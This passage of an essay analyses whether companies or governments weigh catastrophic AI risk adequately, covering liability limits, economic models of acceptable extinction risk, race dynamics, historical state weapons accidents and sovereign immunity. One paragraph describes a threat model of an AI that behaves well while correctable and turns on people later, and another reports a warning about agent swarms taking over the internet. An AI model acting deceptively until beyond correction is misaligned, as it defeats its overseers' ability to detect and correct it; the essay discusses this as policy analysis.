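Removing limited liability might still make owners more careful about a $50 trillion disaster, because they would have five times as much to lose. In the earlier example, that change would cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because such a disaster would destroy much of the owners' other wealth even if nobody sued them.

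The harm from human extinction would far exceed any private fortune. The Stanford economist Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, or about 110 times what the country produces in a year. But shareholders would lose only their shares, as they would in a bankruptcy. A company that considers only its finances therefore has no more reason to prevent extinction than to prevent bankruptcy. It also has no reason to pay for a precaution that would prevent extinction but still leave a disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

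Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem", because courts could hold few if any parties to account afterwards. Governments have often stepped in where private insurers could not cope, as the United States has for terrorism and nuclear accidents. They do so partly out of self-interest, because a government can't credibly refuse to help the victims of a huge disaster, so it saves money by making companies contribute beforehand. Trout notes that this motive disappears for extinction, which would leave governments judgment-proof too. The paper proposes charging AI developers fees in advance.

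### The owners would die too

Human extinction would kill a company's owners and staff too, which gives them a reason to avoid it that doesn't depend on the courts. This is a stronger deterrent than bankruptcy, because most people value their lives far more than their shares.

An AI company's owners and employees would die too, but they would bear very little of the total loss. If there are 10,000 of them, they make up about one in 820,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people. A large public company has many more shareholders, but even ten million would be only one in 820.

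This matters most for spending on care. Someone who values her life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. At that rate, the company's 10,000 people would together pay $1 billion to remove a 1% risk of extinction, while the American population would pay $34 trillion. A $5 billion safety programme that removed the risk would cost more than it was worth to the people in the company, but far less than it was worth to the country. Even if the people in the company valued their own lives a hundred times as highly, they would together pay only $100 billion.

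Jones estimates how much a country of entirely selfish people should spend on reducing the risk of extinction, allowing for the chance that the money achieves little. In 10 million simulations, with the risk over the next decade or so between 0% and 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, where the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Counting future generations would raise these figures, but even selfish people should support a large budget as long as everyone contributes. A single company has little reason to pay for a benefit that goes to the whole country.

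### When everyone shares the gamble

A company will not necessarily take too much risk just because most of the victims would be outsiders. If everyone shared the benefits and costs of AI in the same proportion as they shared the danger, a selfish owner would want what was best for everybody.

In the earlier two-firm example, going fast was worth $0.4 trillion to a company and raised the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction. If the company shared that money equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get $49. Hardly anyone would accept an extra 2% chance of death for $49, and the company's own people wouldn't either. They are tempted because they would split the money among only 10,000 people, for $40 million each.

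Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows formally why the number of victims can drop out of the calculation. Suppose that using AI for another year raises everyone's consumption by a proportion g, but has a probability δ of killing everyone. Let N be the number of people, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. It is worth continuing as long as

δNv ≤ gN.

N cancels from both sides, leaving v ≤ g/δ, because a larger population would mean both more deaths and more people getting richer.

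A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that the average person consumes in a year. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should keep using it until that ratio reaches 10. The ratio rises to that level as people grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

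How long people should run the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. People should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

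Jones also considers a single gamble at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate | AI makes consumption unlimited at once, with no change in the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
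| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Longer lives justify much more risk than riches do when γ is 2 or 3, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. These limits are the most risk a selfish but well-informed public should accept, and even the cautious ones are high. They also rest on the assumption that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and taking that view into account would lower the limits.

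### Owners with more to gain

Real owners don't share the benefits equally with everyone else. Jones's formula for welfare when γ is 2 can show how far this might distort their choice. In this formula, a living person's welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is her consumption as a multiple of the American average, and death has a value of zero. Someone with average consumption has a welfare of 6, and unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7.

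Suppose 10,000 people would share the $2 trillion prize in the two-firm example. Each would get $200 million, which yields $6 million a year at 3% interest. Going fast raises their chance of winning from 50% to 70%. An employee who consumes $40,000 a year would accept about 3 percentage points of extra extinction risk for that higher chance, so she would favour going fast. An executive who consumes $400,000 a year would hold back, because the prize adds little to her welfare and she would accept only about 0.3 points.

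The fear of death may therefore restrain rich executives more than the calculation based on $40 million each suggests. But people who gain nothing if one company beats another should accept no extra risk, and an extra 0.3% chance of extinction means more than 20 million deaths on average. The calculation also assumes that executives want only to consume more. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want to speed up AI, and someone who can already buy anything she wants might still care a great deal about being first.

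When everyone benefits by the same percentage, richer people should accept less risk. If γ is 2 and growth is 10% a year, the average American should accept an annual risk of up to 1.7%, while someone who consumes ten times as much should accept at most 0.14%. But a rich owner with a large stake in the gains can have reason to accept more risk than poorer people, so it matters how the gains are distributed.

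### People who cannot wait

Age can divide people even if they all expect the same benefits. Bostrom considers only people alive today, and compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that successful AI would keep death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years.

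That figure assumes that people value the thousandth extra year as much as the first. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. The figure also assumes that the only alternative is never to build the technology. When he allows for waiting while safety improves, the best choice depends on a person's life expectancy, but it is often a delay of months or a few years.

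Suppose the risk from launching is 20% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, a 50-year-old with 30 years left should want to launch immediately. Someone with the average 40 years left should wait about eight months, and a 20-year-old with 60 years left should wait about four years. So a middle-aged executive who cares only about her own survival might hurry when her younger customers would want her to wait, even if nobody made money from the decision.

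People's opinions don't follow their ages that closely. Although he is 58, Haggstrom criticises the paper in *Full speed ahead* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Many older people also want a future for their grandchildren. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not argue that his focus on existing people was correct, or that he endorsed it all things considered.

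Concern for future generations can favour either caution or risk-taking, depending on whether AI extends lives. In Jones's model, if AI mainly makes people richer and doesn't extend their lives, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as people give the distant future more weight. But if AI does extend lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because future people would live longer too.

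Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. One reason is that an individual who waits too long will die of old age, while humanity will not. Binder adds that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction, because a selfish developer might use a new technique to launch a somewhat safer AI system sooner instead of waiting for it to become safer still.

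### Different beliefs about the danger

A company can also take too much risk because its leaders underestimate the danger, even if they have to pay for every harm and care about everyone equally. In the two-firm example with a $30 trillion catastrophe, a fully liable company goes slowly. But if its leaders thought going fast added 1 percentage point of risk instead of 2, they would expect the added risk to cost $0.3 trillion, less than the $0.4 trillion gain, and would go fast.

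Small disagreements about the risk of extinction can matter just as much. When γ is 1, the optimal choice in Jones's model is 40 years of AI if the annual risk is 1%, but none if it is 2%. Experts disagree by much more than one percentage point. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of AI's existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

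Competition makes the optimists' errors more dangerous. Suppose the extra risk from going fast is 2%, and five fully liable companies honestly estimate it at 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%. Their average is right, but the company with the lowest estimate still goes fast, because any company would do so if it put the extra risk below about 1.3%. People who think AI is safe may also be more willing to found or lead an AI company.

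Pessimists can also persuade themselves to race. As Jones told Gilson (2026), a lab that expects its rivals to carry on can reason that it may be safer than they are. Someone can therefore believe both that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, including her, and that her own work reduces that chance. Liability can't correct such a belief, but independent tests of how dangerous the systems are might.

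### Liability for smaller disasters

Liability might still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller accidents they can afford. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by 2 percentage points. It saves the company $2 billion in expected damages, so the company buys it. If the precaution also halves a 1% risk of extinction, everyone benefits at no extra cost. If there were no risk of the smaller accident, the company's 10,000 people would value the precaution at only $500 million to protect their own lives, and the company might not buy it.

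Some precautions plausibly reduce both ordinary harms and the risk of extinction. Secure computers make it harder for criminals to steal a model, whether they want to empty bank accounts or build a biological weapon. A reliable way to shut down a misbehaving system could stop a costly error or a catastrophe. In *The limits of liability*, the legal scholar Weil (2024) proposes punitive damages after near misses, to give companies more reason to take precautions that also reduce the larger danger. He accepts that this would fail for dangers that give no warning, and Trout doubts that courts could easily find smaller harms that reliably indicate the larger danger.

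Liability for ordinary accidents could even draw effort away from preventing extinction. A company with a fixed number of safety researchers might assign them to faults that lead to lawsuits, such as bad medical advice, instead of research into whether future systems will remain under human control. That research is also what economists call a public good, because rivals can use its results without paying for them. Weil points out that liability alone doesn't solve this problem.

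Liability also doesn't cover every decision that adds to the danger. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model and training. This helps weaker labs catch up, and the leading labs respond by hurrying and taking less care. No court could sensibly make the first developer pay for any harm that results.

The link would be weakest for an AI system that behaved well while people could still correct it and turned on them only when they no longer could. Such a system might cause no accidents for courts to punish before then. If it did make small mistakes, its developer might train it to stop making them without changing what it would do later, which would remove the warning those mistakes gave.

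## Do governments weigh catastrophic AI risk better than companies do?

A government has much more reason than a company to prevent a national catastrophe, but leaders don't always act on it. Several states have run extremely dangerous programmes in secret. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies asked for slower development, and the president of the United States refused.

### Why a government should be more careful

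A company answers to its owners, while an elected government answers to everyone who would suffer in a disaster in its country. People who live near a chemical plant, for example, can vote for politicians who promise to make it safer.

A government also pays for disasters it didn't cause. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Congress approved about $4.6 trillion in relief. Governments lose tax revenue too when the economy shrinks. American federal taxes amount to about 17% of national output, so the $7.6 trillion of lost output in Cutler and Summers's estimate would cost the federal government about $1.3 trillion. Together, the relief and lost taxes come to $5.9 trillion, which is more than any of the five AI companies in the earlier table is worth. So even a government that cared only about its own budget would have more to lose than any of those companies.

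A government also cannot use bankruptcy to escape the consequences of a catastrophe. The owners of a failed company can start another one, but a government that defaults on its debts still has the same people to protect, so it has a reason to limit the damage from an accident as well as to prevent one. In the earlier example, a shutdown system that would halve a $10 trillion catastrophe was worth nothing to a company with $1 trillion in assets. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, it would be worth $50 billion to a government that bore all the harm.

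### How much of the harm a government counts

A government that cares only about its own country ignores the harm to everyone else. If AI killed everyone on Earth, the deaths would divide as follows.

| Group | People | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and staff of an AI company | 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| United States | 340 million | 4% |
| China | 1.4 billion | 17% |
| World | 8.2 billion | 100% |

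The US government would count 34,000 times as many deaths as the company, but it would still ignore 96% of them.

Even if the US government counted only American deaths, which would be about 4% of the total in an extinction, it should still want a company to slow down. In the earlier two-firm example, going fast gained a company $0.4 trillion and added 2 percentage points of risk. If each American life is worth $10 million, a 2% risk of extinction is an expected loss of $68 trillion for Americans alone.

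The share of harm that falls abroad matters more for a smaller catastrophe. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $30 trillion, and a quarter of that would fall on the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. The extra risk from going fast then costs the country $0.15 trillion. If the company's rival is foreign, the country gains $0.4 trillion from speed, so the government would want its company to go fast. It would prefer caution only if more than two-thirds of the harm fell at home.

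If both companies are American, the country gets the prize whoever wins. Hurrying only brings the prize forward by a year, which is worth $0.06 trillion, but if both companies hurry, the country's share of the expected harm rises by $0.3 trillion, so the government should make both slow down. The same government can therefore have good reason to stop a race between its own companies and to join one against a foreign company.

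Security concerns can make a race against a foreign rival even more tempting, because a country that comes second may fear losing a war as well as the customers a company would lose. Suppose the government thinks a military advantage would be worth $4 trillion, on top of the $2 trillion commercial prize. Going fast is then worth $1.2 trillion to the country, which is twice the extra expected harm to the whole world. The government might therefore hurry even if it counted every foreign victim of the disaster. Like a company, it may also think waiting is no safer if it expects its rival to take the same risk anyway.

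### Leaders have their own losses to think about

Leaders make a government's decisions, and an elected leader whose policy fails usually risks nothing worse than losing office, however many people the failure hurts. This limits a leader's losses much as limited liability limits a shareholder's.

Suppose a president is losing a war and will lose the next election if he makes peace. If he fights on, he has a 20% chance of a victory that would save his career and an 80% chance of a much worse defeat. The country would gain 10 from victory, lose 10 from peace, and lose 50 from the worse defeat. If he fights on, it would therefore lose 38 on average, nearly four times as much as from peace. The president may still fight on, because it is his only chance of staying in office.

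Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection". *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses it in decisions about foreign intervention, where a leader knows much more than the public. Voters can't easily tell bad luck from recklessness, so they judge a leader by results. The threat of removal discourages some leaders from starting a risky war, but gives a leader whose war is going badly a reason to continue it.

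A leader might gamble on AI in the same way if her country was falling behind, or if her popularity depended on a boom in AI investment. A leader whose position was secure would gain less from the gamble.

Terms of office also affect how leaders weigh risk. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, so if a decision in November 2026 added a risk spread evenly over the next ten years, only about a fifth of that risk would fall while he was president. The cost of slowing down would come much sooner. When company heads called for a slower pace in September, AI-related shares fell around the world, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, has no term limit, which gives him reason to think further ahead, but he doesn't have to face voters if a secret programme goes wrong.

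Leaders can also be too cautious, because voters notice an accident more readily than the benefits of a technology their government has blocked. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its own reactors and burned more fossil fuel. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Governments may overreact to a danger people have just seen and still do too little about dangers that nobody has seen yet.

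### How states have handled their own dangerous programmes

The American project to build an atomic bomb considered the risk of extinction. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse and ignite the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

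Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later described the decision to the writer Pearl Buck. By her account, he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that the physicists had ever found such a probability, so the figure may reflect Compton's memory of the choice more than how the project made it.

Three in a million is a strict standard. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths, about 400 of them American. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the lower of the two median estimates of existential risk was 5%, nearly 17,000 times that standard.

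The way the Manhattan Project decided whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere is less reassuring. A small group of scientists settled the question in secret, during a war, while working on the bomb themselves. Teller and two colleagues wrote a formal report on the danger in 1946, a year after the first test. They concluded that ignition was unlikely but still recommended more research.

Later calculations were sometimes wrong. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and it exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Radioactive fallout landed on islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom could vote in American elections.

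The American government also exposed its own citizens to fallout from tests in Nevada, which contaminated milk with radioactive iodine. Iodine collects in the thyroid gland, and scientists at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that the contamination would cause about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer, though the number could be anywhere from 11,000 to 212,000. After fallout damaged Kodak's film, the company threatened to sue, and officials agreed to warn it about future tests but did not warn the families who drank the milk.

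The Soviet Union hid its accidents more thoroughly. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret plutonium plant near Kyshtym. The authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area, many of them months after the explosion. The government didn't publicly admit the accident until 1989.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and failed to replace it. The government blamed contaminated meat, partly because the truth would have revealed that it was breaking a treaty against biological weapons. Doctors therefore treated patients without a public explanation of what had infected them. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged the military's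 responsibility in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

These governments had a lot to lose from a disaster at home, but secrecy protected officials from blame, and fear of a foreign enemy made the programmes seem worth the danger. Asbestos and cigarette makers also hid hazards for decades, but private companies usually can't make it a crime for their neighbours to investigate.

Governments have also stopped dangerous activities in ways that no company could. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, after years of public alarm about fallout. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Nixon's choice was easier because the United States already had nuclear weapons, so biological ones added little to its power. A government that thinks AI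 will decide who dominates the world would be giving up much more if it stopped developing AI.

### Are public facilities safer than private ones?

Ordinary power plants and water utilities allow a fairer comparison, because public and private owners do the same work under the same rules. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared how well publicly and privately owned facilities in the United States complied with environmental law. They studied air pollution violations at 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals between 2000 and 2011, and drinking water violations at 4,277 large water utilities between 2010 and 2013. After adjusting for differences such as size and local poverty, they found that the public facilities broke the rules more often.

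| Type of violation | Difference at public facilities | Increase relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of air pollution law during a year | 1 percentage point more likely | 9% |
| High-priority violation of air pollution law during a year | 1 percentage point more likely | 20% |
| Drinking water health violations | 0.02 more a year | 14% |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 0.18 more a year | 29% |

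The failures to test and report are probably the best evidence of how well a utility is managed, because a dirty river can cause it to break a health rule but doesn't prevent it from taking a sample.

Konisky and Teodoro give two main reasons for the difference. A public manager often needs politicians to approve higher charges before she can buy better equipment, whereas a private firm can more easily pass the cost on to its customers. Regulators also have less power over public bodies. The public the regulator is supposed to protect ends up paying the fine, and nobody can threaten to put a city's only water supplier out of business. A public body can also ask politicians to change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of legal battles over its Tellico Dam, and then Congress exempted the dam from the law.

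The evidence on punishment is weaker. Public power plants and hospitals that broke air pollution law were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones. Regulators also seemed slightly less likely to take other action against public facilities, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance. The difference in violations could also be due to chance when Konisky and Teodoro include every type of facility under the air pollution law, not just power plants and hospitals.

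The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that public ownership makes people careful, but it isn't an argument for leaving private firms unregulated, because the private facilities did better under a regulator that could inspect, fine and close them. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) suggests remedies other than privatisation, including stronger incentives for public agencies and help with compliance.

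Nuclear power is a more dangerous example. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that competed in electricity markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at unsold ones and found that safety improved after the sales. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), she writes more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved.

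The sellers were utilities with regulated prices, and many were private, so the sales don't test state ownership directly, but they show that a profit motive can favour safety. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down after an incident, and under competition its owner bears more of that loss. An AI company would have a similar incentive if faults regularly took its products off the market. But this incentive comes from ordinary breakdowns, and nobody can tell from a few years of records whether the chance of a meltdown has changed.

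### The heads of AI companies ask to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement, while Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown.

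Amodei wanted companies to keep developing models but leave more time for testing, according to Al Bayan's *ترامب يرفض فرملة الذكاء الاصطناعي.. والصين في قلب السباق*. He proposed starting with independent evaluators, followed by common safety standards and later cooperation between governments. He also insisted that the United States should slow down by no more than its lead over China and keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

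Trump rejected the idea within days. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins", called the warnings a hoax, and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. In June he had signed an order that let developers voluntarily submit models for government testing before release but created no licensing system.

Other parts of the American government were more willing to act. Reuters reported that senators from both parties were discussing a bill that would require AI developers to show they were taking reasonable precautions and let the commerce secretary send auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models. The bill might also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules, saying existing powers were enough.

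### Why the president was less cautious than the companies

Trump may think the danger is small. In an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November, the journalist Ross Douthat told him that some company heads put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that Trump replied that the risk was less real than people claimed and that the government could manage it. A president who believes this can refuse to slow AI development even if he cares about every citizen. Company heads see unreleased models and may know more than he does, though they may also exaggerate the power of what they sell.

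Trump and the companies also have different races in mind. Each company fears the others as well as China, so a rule that slowed them all could make them safer without changing who was ahead. Trump told CBS that the race was between the United States and China alone. That fits the earlier example, in which a government has reason to hurry against a foreign rival. But it doesn't fully explain his refusal, because Amodei's plan would have kept the United States ahead. Nobody can measure that lead precisely, though, and Trump may not want to risk getting it wrong.

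David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused the companies of acting out of self-interest and suspected Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. Costly audits could do that, but a slowdown at the most advanced companies would help others catch up. According to The Straits Times, Sacks also told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. If he is right, the threat of lawsuits is already making AI companies more cautious, at least about disasters for which courts could make them pay.

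Sacks added that frightened companies could slow down without anyone's permission. This is a weakness in their position, since asking for a rule is much easier than giving up a lead. But a sincere company might also refuse to slow down alone, because each firm in the two-firm example does better by moving fast, whatever its rival does. Asking for a common rule therefore doesn't show whether a company head is sincere, and a slowdown that put the company at a disadvantage would be better evidence.

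These statements also don't show that companies are generally more careful than governments, because the companies were building the very systems that alarmed them. The president was declining to stop the companies, and if the danger is as great as Amodei fears, both he and they accepted too much of it.

### Where the United States and China stand now

Trump softened his language on AI after the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. He would not accept rules that put the United States far behind China. In Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, linked the change to the election and to growing public support for regulation. If she is right, voters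 can make a president more careful, though Trump's policy has so far changed less than his language.

On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him as opposing "robust" regulation, while Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* says he opposed "globalist" regulation. If he objected only to international rules, he could still sign an American law, but both articles report that he also opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

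China has guardrails on AI, although Trump has said it has none. Xiao says the country has a fairly complete system of AI regulation, including rules for AI agents and for systems that imitate people. Chinese safety frameworks have also covered the loss of human control since 2024. A Reuters investigation, relayed by Al Bayan, found that these frameworks describe advanced systems trying to expand their own resources and abilities. But a rule about chatbots that imitate people doesn't limit how quickly a company can build a more dangerous model, and none of these statements commits China to slowing down.

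China has presented itself as the supporter of international cooperation. *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi announced the creation of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July. AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reports that Xi called for closer cooperation on AI again in Shenzhen, in the same week that the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. Cooperation would suit China partly because it is behind and wants those chips.

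The same rivalry makes each side suspicious of proposals to slow down. Kommersant's *Трамп отверг замедление развития ИИ из-за угрозы уничтожения человечества* observes that limits can look like a handicap to Washington and, to Beijing, like an American attempt to lock in a lead. Amodei's terms gave Beijing some grounds for that suspicion, because they would have slowed the United States only as long as China stayed behind. The Chinese state-backed Global Times accused him of Cold War thinking.

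The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the Shenzhen meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said further talks would cover ways to test advanced models and keep humans in control. He said the two governments would also set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Such a channel could help contain an accident that crossed borders, but only if governments reported their own failures quickly, which the Soviet Union refused to do after Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk.

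## Can a state be made to pay for harm done by its AI?

Victims can rarely make a state pay for the harm it causes unless the state has agreed to pay. Unlike a judgment-proof company, a rich state could often afford the damages, but sovereign immunity keeps most claims out of court. Governments have waived parts of this immunity, but usually not the parts that would matter most after an accident in a state AI programme.

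### Suing the American government at home

Until 1946, most people injured by the US government's negligence could get compensation only if Congress passed a special law for them. The Federal Tort Claims Act now lets them sue the government for its employees' negligence, much as they could sue a private employer. But courts can't award punitive damages against the government, and the Supreme Court has ruled that the act does not allow strict liability. A private firm has to pay if its blasting cracks a wall, even if it was careful, but the government would owe nothing for the same accident.

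The act also has a discretionary-function exception, which protects the government from lawsuits over decisions that require judgement and could reflect social, economic or political policy. A postal driver who runs a red light makes no such decision, so a cyclist he hits can sue the government. But the exception applies when an official decides how much risk a weapons programme should impose on the public, even if she decides badly.

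This exception blocked claims by people who lived downwind of the nuclear tests in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 of them sued over about 500 deaths and injuries, according to the Tenth Circuit's *Irene H. Allen v. United States* (1987). They alleged that officials had run the tests carelessly, monitored the fallout badly and failed to warn them. The trial judge picked 24 claims to set a framework for the rest. In 1984 he ruled for the government on 14 and against it on nine, leaving one undecided. The appeals court then threw out the nine successful claims because it considered the choices about safety and warnings discretionary, which protected the government even if officials had been careless. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to LSU Law's *Atomic Fallout Cases*.

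The exception doesn't protect an official who breaks a specific, binding rule, because she had no choice to make. In a later case, Norris, a judge on another federal appeals court, refused to let the government use the exception to end, before trial, the claims of 220 people who had worked at the Nevada site. By contrast, the Environmental Law Reporter's *Begay v. United States* (1985) describes a ruling that the exception protected officials who had never set safety standards for uranium mines or warned the miners of known dangers. A government that wrote precise safety rules for its AI laboratories and broke them would therefore be easier to sue than one that wrote no rules.

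Congress eventually paid some of the fallout victims anyway. Under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, people who had lived in certain areas and developed certain cancers could claim $50,000 without proving that fallout had caused their illness. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 12/18/2025* (2025) lists 27,309 successful claims of this kind under the old rules, worth about $1.37 billion. The programme stopped accepting claims in June 2024, but Congress revived it in July 2025 and doubled the payment to $100,000.

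This compensation helped many families, but it could have done little to make the tests safer. American agencies now value a life at $10 million, 200 times the original payment, which came almost 40 years after the first Nevada test. The officials who ran the tests could not have known that a later Congress would pay anything, and the money did not come out of their budgets.

### Companies that work for the government

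In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Private companies would probably do much of the work, as they did on the original project. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for a profit of one dollar, and the government agreed to cover its losses.

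Contractors can share some of the government's protection. In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the maker of military equipment is not liable for a defective design if:

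- the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
- the equipment met them, and
- the manufacturer warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The court reasoned that choosing a design for military equipment is a discretionary function. If contractors had to pay for harm caused by the government's choices, they would charge the government more.

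An AI developer might struggle to meet the first condition, because nobody can write out a neural network's behaviour in advance the way an engineer can draw a hatch. The developer's case would be stronger if officials had examined and approved its training plan, tests and safeguards in detail, and much weaker if the government had only bought access to a model the company already sold to others. The condition about warnings is useful for safety, because a contractor loses the defence if it hides a danger it knows about.

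Victims can also be left unable to recover from either the government or its contractor. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers negligence by government employees but not by independent contractors. If a contractor's design choice caused a disaster, the government could argue that its employees had done nothing wrong, and the contractor could argue that officials had approved the design.

Contractors don't always escape liability. The Environmental Law Reporter's *McKay v. United States* (1983) describes a ruling, five years before *Boyle*, that landowners could sue the companies that ran Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver, over radioactive contamination. In a separate case, neighbours of the plant won a $375 million settlement from two contractors in 2016. The government had promised to cover what both companies owed, so taxpayers paid.

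An indemnity and an immunity both reduce a company's reason to take care, but an indemnity gives the government a strong financial reason to insist on it. In the earlier worked example, freeing the company from lawsuits raised the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe to about 1.7%. If the government had promised to pay the victims in full, its expected bill would be about $167 billion. Making the company spend another $28 billion on care would reduce that bill to $10 billion. If the company and the government were both immune, the victims would bear the loss.

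### Suing a foreign government

An accident in a state AI programme might mostly hurt people in other countries. If the programme were American, they normally couldn't sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, because it excludes injuries suffered abroad, even if the careless decision was made in Washington. They would have to sue the United States in their own courts, where it could again claim immunity.

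Americans face the same difficulty when they sue other governments, as Missouri found when it sued China over the COVID-19 pandemic. The suit, filed in April 2020, also named the Chinese Communist Party and seven other Chinese bodies. It alleged that carelessness had let the virus escape from a laboratory in Wuhan, that officials had hidden the outbreak, and that China had hoarded masks. The origin of the virus remains disputed, but the judges had to assume that the allegations were true when deciding whether the case could proceed.

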